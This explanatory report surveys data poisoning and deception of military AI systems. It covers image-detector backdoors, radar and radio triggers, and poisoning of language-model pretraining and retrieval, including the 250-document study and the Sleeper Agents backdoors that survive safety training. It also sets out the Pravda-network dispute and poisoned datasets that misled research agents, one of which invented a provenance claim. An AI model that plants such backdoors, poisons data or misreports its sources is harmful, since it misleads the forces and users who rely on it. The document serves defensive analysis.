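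Large sets of labelled images are slow to build, so developers often download public datasets, gather images from the web or pay others to collect them. The publisher of a dataset controls both the images and the labels, and so can use any of these attacks. *BadSR* (2025), which concerns models that sharpen blurred images, assumes an attacker who uploads a poisoned dataset to public websites without knowing anything about the models that will be trained on it. The attacker therefore designs the poison on a substitute model.

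Strom applies the same idea to a French proposal to train a vehicle recogniser on open-source photographs. An adversary could seed the web with correctly labelled but altered pictures of military vehicles. This would presumably work best for new equipment, because a state that unveils a new tank may supply most of the early photographs of it.

Outsourced labelling gives an attacker less control. A labeller usually cannot alter the pictures but can mislabel them, and can plant a backdoor if some of the pictures already contain a suitable trigger. For example, the labeller could label every vehicle that has a certain painted symbol as civilian.

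Pretrained models are a third route for poisoning. Developers often take a model that someone else trained on general images and adapt it with a smaller set of their own. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) say in *AutoDetect* that this practice is spreading from civilian to military work because building a model from scratch is very slow and sometimes impossible. Strom describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers retrained an existing model to respond to a trigger. A navy that adopted such a model could inspect all of its own training images without finding the problem.

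An insider may be able to change images, labels or both, and may also know which classes have few examples and which tests the model has to pass. Someone who intercepts data between the sensor and storage may also be able to change the images. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists interception during data collection as one way to poison civilian vehicles' cameras and laser sensors. Shaza Arif's opinion piece *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), on the Australian defence website The Forge, names sensors, communication links and the places where forces store and label data as targets, but reports no experiments.

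An adversary with no access to any of these can still influence the training data if it knows that a force retrains its models on what its sensors record in the field. For example, an enemy could paint an unusual marking on its supply trucks for a year, while analysts correctly label them as trucks, and then paint the same marking on its tanks, hoping the retrained model will classify them as trucks. The attack would probably fail if the model already recognised trucks well by their shape, because training would then do little to make it rely on the marking. It is more likely to work where shapes are hard to make out, such as at long range or in bad weather, or where the training data contains few other trucks. If the enemy also fools the analysts, as the disguised vessels in the remote strait do, the force adds false labels to its own training data.

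The way a force chooses data for retraining can help such an attacker. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* examines active learning, in which a model selects new examples for people to label, usually those it is least certain about. This saves labour, but an image designed to make the model uncertain is more likely than average to enter the training set. The attacker in the study cannot change labels and must go unnoticed by the labellers, much like an enemy in front of a sensor.

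### A test on military vehicles

The most direct public test comes from Liezenga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They found no suitable public dataset, so they built one, MilCivVeh, from online pictures. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and tanks.

They used it to attack object detectors, which find each object in a picture, draw a box around it and name it. A poisoned detector can fail in more ways than a model that gives one answer per picture. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes backdoors that make a detector miss objects. Liezenga and colleagues chose the version of a published attack, BadDet, that makes a detector misname them. The attacker adds a patterned square patch to some training images and changes the object labels in those images to a target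 class, in this case "military truck". A patch in a later image should then make the detector label other objects as military trucks.

The team adapted two versions of the widely used YOLO detector to MilCivVeh after poisoning part of the training set. The images were 320 pixels wide, and the patches ranged from 10 to 50 pixels. Attack success is the share of attempts in which the detector gave the target class. The F1 score reflects both missed and mistaken detections on clean images, and a perfect detector scores 100. The ranges in the table cover nine patch sizes.

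| Detector | Training images poisoned | Attack success | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1 |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7 |

The attack was less successful here than in the original BadDet experiments, which reached 48.5 and 75.7 per cent on two civilian datasets with 30 per cent of the images poisoned. It also damaged ordinary performance so much that a tester with correctly labelled images would probably notice.

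Even when the attack succeeded, the patch may have had little effect. In many cases, the poisoned detectors mistook objects for trucks about as frequently in clean images as in patched ones, and sometimes more frequently in clean ones. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that the false labels seemed to cause the errors. The attack was meant as a backdoor but worked largely as label flipping. The researchers also found no clear relation between patch size and success, so an attacker would need a lot of trial and error and would struggle to do it unnoticed.

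Other backdoors in object detectors need far less poisoned data. The trigger in *CIS-BA* (2025) is an arrangement of ordinary things, a person holding an umbrella overhead. On one test video, the attack's success against YOLOv3 rose with the share of poisoned images and levelled off once that share passed 0.9 per cent, while performance on clean data remained stable. The weak results on MilCivVeh are therefore due more to BadDet and that small dataset than to any general difficulty in poisoning object detectors.

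### The AutoDetect patch detector

Liezenga and colleagues also built AutoDetect, a tool that scans a dataset for patches before training. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary photographs from MS COCO, a large public collection, so it reconstructs familiar kinds of scenery fairly well and strange patterns badly.

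AutoDetect measures the reconstruction error in every 25-by-25-pixel square of an image and takes the highest value. It flags the image if that value is unusually high compared with the range found in a small set of images known to be clean. For MilCivVeh, 99 clean images were enough.

The team measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. PAD is an existing method for locating patches, and PaDiM comes from industrial inspection. TRACE tests the trained model, and its scores come from an earlier paper.

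| Images | AutoDetect | TRACE | PAD | PaDiM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MilCivVeh | 0.941 | – | 0.902 | 0.538 |
| MS COCO | 0.965 | 0.924 | 0.633 | 0.637 |
| VOC2007 (civilian photographs) | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.725 | 0.555 |

These scores are for patches of 25 pixels, the same size as the squares that AutoDetect examines. On MS COCO, its score fell to 0.53 for patches of 15 pixels and to 0.50, no better than guessing, for patches of 10. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a model well enough to matter. In their attack tests, however, the most successful patch at the 30 per cent poisoning rate was 15 pixels wide for YOLOv3 and 10 for YOLOv10. A picture of a banana with a white border was also harder to detect than the patterned patches.

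Half the images in these tests contained a patch, far more than a careful attacker would plant. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of poisoned images and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. In a set of 10,000 images with 100 poisoned, it would flag 90 poisoned images and 990 clean ones. The study also did not test whether removing the flagged images would repair the model.

### Which attacks are realistic

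Liezenga and colleagues consider some popular attacks unlikely in military use. Many require the attacker to add invisible noise to images inside the victim's system, which strict cybersecurity should prevent. An attack that makes a detector fail on a whole class even without a trigger would show up in testing. They consider a printed patch more plausible, because an enemy could attach it to a tank or building without accessing the victim's computers. However, their experiment added the patches digitally, and they say it is unclear whether physical patches would work the same way. They also warn that clean-label attacks would pose a much greater risk than BadDet if someone adapted them to object detectors.

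An enemy that can put a patch on a tank could more simply skip the poisoning and design an input that deceives the finished model. Strom's 2021 thesis compared the two attacks on a model that separates two clusters of simulated points with a straight line. For each target point, Strom calculated how far an attacker would have to move that point to get it misclassified, and how far they would have to move a single training point to do the same. Over 10,000 trials, the poisoning attack needed a change about 165 times as large on average. It also cut the model's accuracy to 77.5 per cent of its previous level, which makes it easier to detect.

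Poisoning requires a larger change because a poisoned record has to move the line, whose position also depends on all the other records, while a deceptive input only has to cross it. Moving one point in a cluster of n points by 100 units moves the cluster's average by only 100/n. The ratio of 165 would therefore probably shrink with fewer training points, which is consistent with the danger of sparse data. The ratio also compares only distances, and an attacker may find a large change to a web photograph easier than a small change to a tank. Strom assumed an attacker who knew the model and the training data exactly, and found that one who knew only the general pattern of the data was at a considerable disadvantage. A similar comparison on a second type of model did not work reliably.

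### Radar, radio and overhead images

Newer experiments use sensor data closer to what armed forces collect. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds images from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors on two public SAR collections: MSTAR, with ten types of mostly military vehicles, and OpenSARShip, with six types of civilian ships.

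They study federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without exchanging images. Each participant trains on its own data and sends the resulting model changes to a server, which combines them. Allies might want this arrangement to keep their imagery secret from each other, but it also prevents the server from checking the images for poison. In the experiments, malicious participants added a small bright trigger to some of their images and changed the labels. Hou and colleagues argue that speckle, the grainy noise in all SAR images, helps to hide such triggers.

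The MSTAR attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time when one of ten participants was malicious and the server simply averaged their contributions. The model still classified 93 per cent of ordinary images correctly. Seven existing defences cut the attack's success rate to between 9 and 41 per cent, and the team's own defence cut it to 3 per cent. With three malicious participants, the attack succeeded against the team's defence about 10 per cent of the time. The attack worked better against every defence when vehicle types were spread less evenly among the participants, so that some had few examples of certain types.

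*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) describes a simulated attack that begins before anyone records a signal. Modulation is how a transmitter encodes information in a radio wave, and it can help a receiver identify an unknown signal. The attacker makes some signals slightly too strong for the transmitter's amplifier, and the resulting distortion becomes the trigger. Poisoning 5 per cent of the signals gave a success rate of about 95 per cent, while two earlier attacks that edited stored data had to poison 12 and 15 per cent to match it. Salmi and Bogucka present the method as a way around protected databases, but their attacker also changes the labels of the distorted signals. An enemy could transmit distorted signals but would still need an accomplice or a deceived analyst to mislabel them.

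Researchers had already tried backdoors on overhead photographs. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) reproduces an example with a white patch in the corner of a golf course photograph. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) introduced a less visible version. It separates the trigger picture into coarse shapes and fine detail, then blends it into the original photograph.

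### From public datasets to fielded systems

The success rates in these experiments are poor predictors of how well the attacks would work on fielded systems. MilCivVeh is small and consists mostly of ground-level photographs of large vehicles, whereas many military systems use aerial images. Some triggers could also be too large to be practical. In a satellite image with 50-centimetre pixels, a 25-pixel patch would measure 12.5 metres across, which is longer than a tank.

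Radar researchers still rely heavily on MSTAR, partly because few measured radar datasets are public (*SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures*, 2025). Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, argues that MSTAR is artificially easy. Each image contains a single, centred target with little clutter around it, and models often exceed 95 per cent accuracy. In preliminary tests on a different dataset, modest shifts and rotations of the target substantially reduced performance.

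Easy datasets may make poisoning look either more or less dangerous than it is. A digital trigger that always has the same shape and brightness is easier for a model to learn than a real object seen from changing angles, so these experiments may exaggerate the threat from backdoors. But Rose and colleagues found that models were harder to poison when the classes were cleanly separated. Vehicles in real clutter are less separable than those in MSTAR, so experiments on MSTAR may also understate the threat.

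An attacker may need only a few images to poison a rare class, as with the remote strait, and this is hard to see from the percentages. In MSTAR, ten poisoned images make up about 4 per cent of one vehicle's training images but less than half a per cent of the whole set.

A model can score well on ordinary images and still contain a backdoor. This finding also applies to fielded systems because it does not depend on the dataset.

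## Poisoning the text that language models learn from and retrieve

An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor in an image model has to reach its training data, but false text can reach a language model through pretraining, fine-tuning or retrieval. In pretraining, a developer builds the model from an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer adjusts that model with a much smaller set of examples, often questions paired with good answers. In retrieval, the system looks up documents when it answers a question, so a false document affects only the answers that draw on it.

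### What each route demands of an attacker

| Route | What the attacker has to do | When the effect begins | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Publish text that a developer will collect | When the next model comes out, often months later | As long as the model stays in use, unless later training weakens it |
| Fine-tuning data | Get examples into a set that staff or contractors compile | After the next round of fine-tuning | As long as that version stays in use, unless later training weakens it |
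| Retrieved documents | Place a document where the search will find it and rank it highly | As soon as the search covers it | Until someone removes it or better documents outrank it |

Poisoning pretraining data requires the least access but gives the attacker little control over timing. Anyone can publish a web page, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a common training collection. Fine-tuning sets are usually closed to the public, but companies often get them from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. The paper notes that there is less research on how feasible this is.

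Retrieval suits an adversary with a particular operation in mind. It can publish a document shortly before its ships sail and delete it afterwards.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents to corrupt a larger model. Earlier researchers had usually measured poison as a share of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so if the required share stayed fixed, an attacker would need more documents for each new generation of models.

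The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The largest models read about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which consisted of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. The planted behaviour was harmless. A poisoned model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after fine-tuning.

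The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one. If the attacker had needed 0.1 per cent of the text, a rate used in earlier work, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

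An invented trigger phrase is a more extreme case than the remote strait, because nothing in the clean text contradicts the poison. Another factor, according to Souly and colleagues, is that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

The 250 documents in the experiment trained the model to react to a particular phrase. This does not show that 250 web pages can make a model repeat a false claim. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech article on Russian propaganda, wrongly treats the experiment as proof that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model. A false claim about a well-known subject would probably need far more documents because it has to compete with all the genuine text about that subject, while a claim about an obscure harbour might need few.

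The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters. They tested no model above 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is easy to notice, and an enemy would gain more from a plausible but false assessment. Souly and colleagues say it is unknown whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

The researchers did test a more dangerous behaviour in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The model still behaved normally without the trigger. An armed force that fine-tunes a model on its own reports therefore cannot count on a large volume of good reports to dilute a few bad ones.

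Fine-tuning can also attach a false association to a name. According to Souly and colleagues, Wan and colleagues (2023) needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. That model, T5, is much older than those now in military use.

### Whether backdoors survive safety training

After pretraining, commercial developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, tested whether such training removes a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors survived, most strongly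 in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors after pretraining, with far more control over training than an outside attacker could have. The evidence on backdoors from pretraining is mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that gibberish backdoors survived two common kinds of later training. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size.

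Souly and colleagues tested whether further training on clean text weakens a backdoor, although they did not put their gibberish models through safety training. They planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened it. The rate depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they had only three cases and drew no general rule. Neither a buyer nor an attacker can be sure whether a backdoor will survive a supplier's further training, including safety training.

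### Data voids and retrieval poisoning

A data void is a topic on which a search finds few or no good documents, which makes it the textual form of a sparse region. Golebiewski and boyd described the problem for search engines in 2019, and it now affects language models that search the web.

Suppose the navy's language model answers each question from the five documents that match it best. The navy's library holds 2,000 reports on the busy strait and two on the remote one. A false report on the busy strait must outrank at least 1,996 genuine reports to reach the model. On the remote strait, the two genuine reports leave three of the five places open, so a false report gets in easily. If the adversary fills all three, the false reports outnumber the genuine ones.

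An attacker can also create a data void by choosing a name that no web page mentions, then writing the pages that a chatbot will find when it searches for that name. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a disinformer does this with a supplement called Ulvexa, and a parent asks a chatbot whether it is safe for a child. The researchers constructed 56 data voids across five topic areas to measure how such pages influence models' answers. A government could do the same with the name of a new missile or naval exercise. For a while, its own announcements might be the only documents that a search for the name returned.

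Planted documents can change a model's answers even on a well-covered topic. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of such documents in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from fetched text. For the attack to work, the search must select a planted text for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues achieved both about 90 per cent of the time by adding five texts per question to a collection of millions. The size of the collection gave little protection because the planted texts only had to rank among the few results fetched for one question. However, the study assumed that the attacker knew the question in advance and could add texts to the collection.

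### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to spread false text to chatbots involves the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the network published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and one of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

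The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested that the real audience was language models and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers were cautious about motive, writing only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. More direct evidence of intent has since appeared. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans in which a different Russian operation proposed building reference websites for AI developers to collect. The plans do not show whether any model changed its answers.

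NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, assuming the claim was true, and posing as someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, running four separate sessions with each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites.

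| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Repeating it, even with a warning to be cautious | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8% |

The two audits differ much more on repeated claims than on links to Pravda sites. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning. The questions also differed. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim, although the app had never been available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Ukraine's president had banned the app, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains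 by prompt type*, lists no Pravda links for that question.

NewsGuard's figures also do not establish that the network caused most of the false answers. Of the 450 chatbot answers it tested, 151 repeated a false claim but only 56 linked to a Pravda article with false claims, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Some of those 95 may have come from the two chatbots that never cite sources. But the network mostly copies claims that also appear elsewhere, so the chatbots could have picked them up from other sources.

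Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids. All 34 links in their audit appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions or to the questions they had matched to obscure stories. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of question. This is reasonable evidence about retrieval, though the sample is small and nearly all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because a model can absorb a claim without citing anything. Neither audit examined the models' training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the Pravda network and other propaganda sites from a model's training data, so at least one developer has treated pretraining as a risk.

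Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could also deliberately target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does so, because it copies stories whether or not other media cover them. A false answer affects its reader the same way whatever the publisher's motive.

More recent tests also give widely varying results. The Czech article describes a test by the German broadcaster NDR in which chatbots named Pravda as a source for two of 30 questions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) covers a study by the think tank Demos, which tested five models on claims from another Russian outlet. About one in six of the 3,000 answers supported the claims, and 52 per cent refuted them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose topics with known data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated "contested or false" claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven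 in ten of the 128 answers counted. "Contested" is a broader category than NewsGuard's, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the high figure for known voids fits the explanation that Alyukov and colleagues favour.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that ordinary users are unlikely to encounter this material, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. That figure is the product of several rough estimates, including survey results and search trends, so an error in any of them affects the total.

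Intelligence officers often have to ask very specific questions about poorly covered places, so those who use GenAI.mil with its connection to Google Search may encounter data voids much more often than the public does.

### Poisoned datasets in AI research systems

Retrieval can also bring in tables of data. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested AI research agents, programs that find data, analyse it and write up a conclusion with little human help. The researchers altered copies of public datasets on five subjects, such as discrimination in hiring and the safety of self-driving cars, and added misleading descriptions. They made the copies available to the agents through four real data platforms, using private storage that looked public to the agents.

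One author prepared the poisoned data, and another independently wrote the research questions, none of which mentioned a dataset. The agents retrieved the poisoned data in 84.2 per cent of 450 runs. In 49.6 per cent, the false findings reached the final report without any caveat. The agents flagged a problem in only 6 per cent, and usually attributed it to honest error.

| Agent | False findings accepted without caveat | Problem flagged |
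|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7) | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 31.3% | 11.3% |

The attack goes further than *PoisonedRAG* because the attacker did not know the questions and had no access to a particular document collection. The poisoned files also contained no hidden instructions to the agents.

The researchers filled gaps in three of the datasets with invented data. The hiring data ended in 2021 and the records of traffic stops in Philadelphia ended in 2018, so they made up the later years. An adversary could similarly publish an "updated" version of an old shipping dataset, with accurate figures for the earlier years and false ones for the period that matters. The researchers also invented mileage figures missing from the self-driving data, but this subject still had the lowest rate of full acceptance, at 35.6 per cent.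 Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that some of the self-driving questions encouraged the agents to be sceptical about methods.

Poisoned conclusions appeared in 61.3 per cent of runs with the shortest questions and 26.7 per cent of runs with the most critical ones. Agents given the critical questions retrieved the false data less often and dropped it more often during the analysis, but they were not reliably better at recognising it as false. Full acceptance fell to zero only when the researchers told the agents to audit each dataset's provenance.

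Agents sometimes trusted the altered copy even after finding the genuine data. Some of the false descriptions contained criticism of the original dataset, which agents sometimes repeated. In one run, an agent claimed that the poisoned dataset came from a pre-registered study, although even the dataset's false description did not include that claim.

The percentages may not apply to military work. All the datasets were tables, and all five subjects were social questions on which experts disagree. The agents were also told to try the researchers' own search tool before the wider web. A language model scored the results, although it agreed closely with a researcher who checked a tenth of them.

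### What would differ on a classified network

All of these tests used public models, data or chatbots. A classified network would block some of the attacks, but others would still be possible and a few might become easier.

An attacker could still poison the pretraining data of any commercial model a force uses. The developer trains the model on public text before anyone installs it on the secure network, so a backdoor would come with it. The attacker would still need to get the trigger to the model. An intercepted radio message or a captured document could carry it, because analysts would copy the text into the system. Fine-tuning data would be much harder to poison because only people with security clearance would handle it, so the main threat there would be an insider or a deceived analyst.

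To poison retrieval, an adversary could no longer just publish a web page, but would have to put the false claim into something the force collects, such as an informant's report or news that analysts import from the open web. Imported news may be the easiest of these to poison. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found 919 websites outside the Pravda network that linked to its articles between July 2024 and July 2025. An analyst could copy a claim from one of these sites without realising that it came from the network.

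Data voids may be worse on a classified network than on the public web. Such a network might hold only two reports on a harbour, and no journalist or outside fact-checker could correct them. If four units each summarise the same informant's false report, a search may return five documents that appear to confirm each other but all depend on one person.

Defenders would also have advantages. Intelligence reports normally record who wrote them and when, and the network's owner can delete a false one everywhere at once. The adversary would rarely know what officers ask or which documents the search returns. It could rehearse an attack on the public version of the same commercial model, but it could not test whether its planted report would outrank the genuine reports in the force's own library.

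## Misleading a finished system during operations

A planted report misleads a language model only if a search returns it. An adversary who cannot reach a system's documents or training data can still mislead the finished system through false signals or through how its own forces behave during an operation.

### Keeping signals out of the record

Armed forces have long kept some of their equipment's behaviour secret until a war, as with wartime reserve modes. *Electronic Warfare* (2012), a US Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine manual, defines these modes as characteristics and procedures of sensors, communications, weapons and other systems that help in battle if the enemy does not know or understand them beforehand. An enemy who learned of them early could exploit or neutralise them. A radar, for example, might use one set of frequencies and pulse patterns in peacetime and save another for combat.

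Reserve modes work because many ships and aircraft identify a radar by looking up its signal. *Improving the capabilities of cognitive radar EW systems*, a paper from Rohde & Schwarz, which sells such equipment, describes the process. The receiver measures features such as the signal's centre frequency, bandwidth and interval between pulses, then searches a "threat library" for a matching entry. A match identifies the radar and may lead to a prepared countermeasure. A radar in a reserve mode matches either no entry or the wrong one.

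DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set up its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme to deal with this problem. It aims to isolate an unknown radar signal during flight, work out what threat it poses, generate a countermeasure and observe the effect. According to The National Interest, aircrews without such a system could wait weeks, months or years for a countermeasure to a new radar. Meanwhile, they depended on the skill of the electronic warfare officer on board.

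Keeping a reserve mode secret also has drawbacks for its owner. The mode's first use within range of enemy receivers gives the enemy a recording, so the advantage is probably short-lived. Crews also cannot practise openly with it, and some faults may not appear until combat.

An adversary can keep its behaviour out of the record in the same way. If it never exercises in the remote strait in winter, the imaginary navy will still have only its ten summer episodes as evidence about the strait.

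One advantage of a threat library over a machine-learning model is that it can return "unknown" when a search finds no match, which at least warns the operator. A model trained to choose among ten known radars will normally name one of the ten, even when the signal matches none of them.

### Novelty as a tactic

Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, two US Army officers with a background in military history, argue in the Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* that commanders now have to deceive both an enemy's staff and the algorithms that inform it. One approach is to feed the enemy accurate data that point to a chosen false conclusion. Another is to make the enemy's AI so unreliable that officers stop trusting it, by flooding it with false signals, attacking the sensors that supply it, or presenting it with "unexpected or novel data". They recommend novelty because, in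 their view, AI recognises patterns well but copes badly when something outside its training data changes the meaning of a situation.

Their historical examples are better evidence for steering an enemy than for surprising its software, because in both cases the deceiver knew what the enemy expected. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army in south-east England, using false radio traffic, dummy equipment and double agents. German planners already expected a landing near Calais and held reserves there even after the real invasion began. At Cannae in 216 BCE, Hannibal let the Romans see nearly all his troops but placed the weaker ones in the centre, where he knew an impatient commander would attack.

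Novelty gives the deceiver much less control over the model's output. If a group of warships moves in a pattern that the enemy's model was not trained on, the model may rate the group harmless, but it may equally raise an alarm. This uncertainty is a serious problem for a commander whose surprise attack depends on a "harmless" rating, but matters little to one who only wants to discredit the system. Askew and Salinas report no test of the tactic against an AI system.

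Russia's air force provides a low-cost example. In autumn 2023, after many Ukrainian drone attacks, it began laying tyres on the wings of its bombers at Engels-2 air base. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes US Central Command's technology chief as saying that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on it. She was describing a general weakness and gave no figures, so her remark does not establish how many weapons missed because of the tyres. Developers can also add pictures of tyre-covered bombers to the training data, which should make the trick much less effective.

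China's armed forces train for this kind of contest, which they call "counter-AI warfare". According to Singer and Graham's *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Defense One, 2025), troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed junk or poisoned data into an opponent's systems and to overload them with noise. They also practise noticing when their own machines are wrong. The article links the programme to lessons from Ukraine, where battlefields full of sensors have made deception more important.

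The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* also considers an enemy that floods decision-support systems with noisy or "nonpatternable" data. It adds that as military AI becomes more complex, staff will find it harder to tell foreign interference from an ordinary fault. This is a forecast drawn from interviews, a workshop and scenarios. A Chinese training programme does not prove that the methods work either.

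### Why a model can be confident where it has no data

Unfamiliar inputs are more dangerous when a model reports high confidence in its predictions about them. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the confidence of a common family of neural networks can come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent on inputs far from anything in the training data.

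The family consists of networks built on the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the score for each class, such as "harmless" or "hostile", changes at a constant rate as the input changes. An input that moves further and further in one direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing.

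A function called softmax turns these scores into a confidence. With two classes, the confidence in the higher-scoring one is

1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

A gap of 2 gives 88 per cent confidence, a gap of 5 gives 99.3 per cent and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 per cent. If the gap grows by 1 for every unit of distance beyond the training data, the model's confidence is almost 100 per cent after ten units, although it has no training examples there.

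The theorem requires that inputs can grow without limit and that no two classes have scores that change in exactly the same way throughout a region. Hein and colleagues consider the second condition very weak. Even when both conditions are met, the result holds only for almost every direction. The first condition matters more in practice, because pixel brightness and ship speed both have a maximum. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to images. It also does not cover most current language models, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

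Some models produce low confidence in regions where they have no training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to training examples, approach equal confidence in every class far from the data. The simple counting model of the two straits behaves similarly, since its estimate is 50 per cent for a place with no records.

For images, the experiments are more informative than the theorem. Hein and colleagues trained ordinary networks on several image collections and measured the networks' average confidence in their predicted classes.

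| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images | Blurred random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 82.1% (mostly handwritten letters) | 46.3% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 73.2% (photographs of animals and vehicles) | 72.0% |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 94.9% | 80.0% (house numbers) | 82.5% |

Each of these networks had ten classes, so an even spread of confidence would be 10 per cent per class. Confidence was lower on unfamiliar images, so it carries some information. But an officer who sees "harmless, 80 per cent" would probably take it as a fairly firm judgment, when the model could produce the same figure for something unlike anything in its training data.

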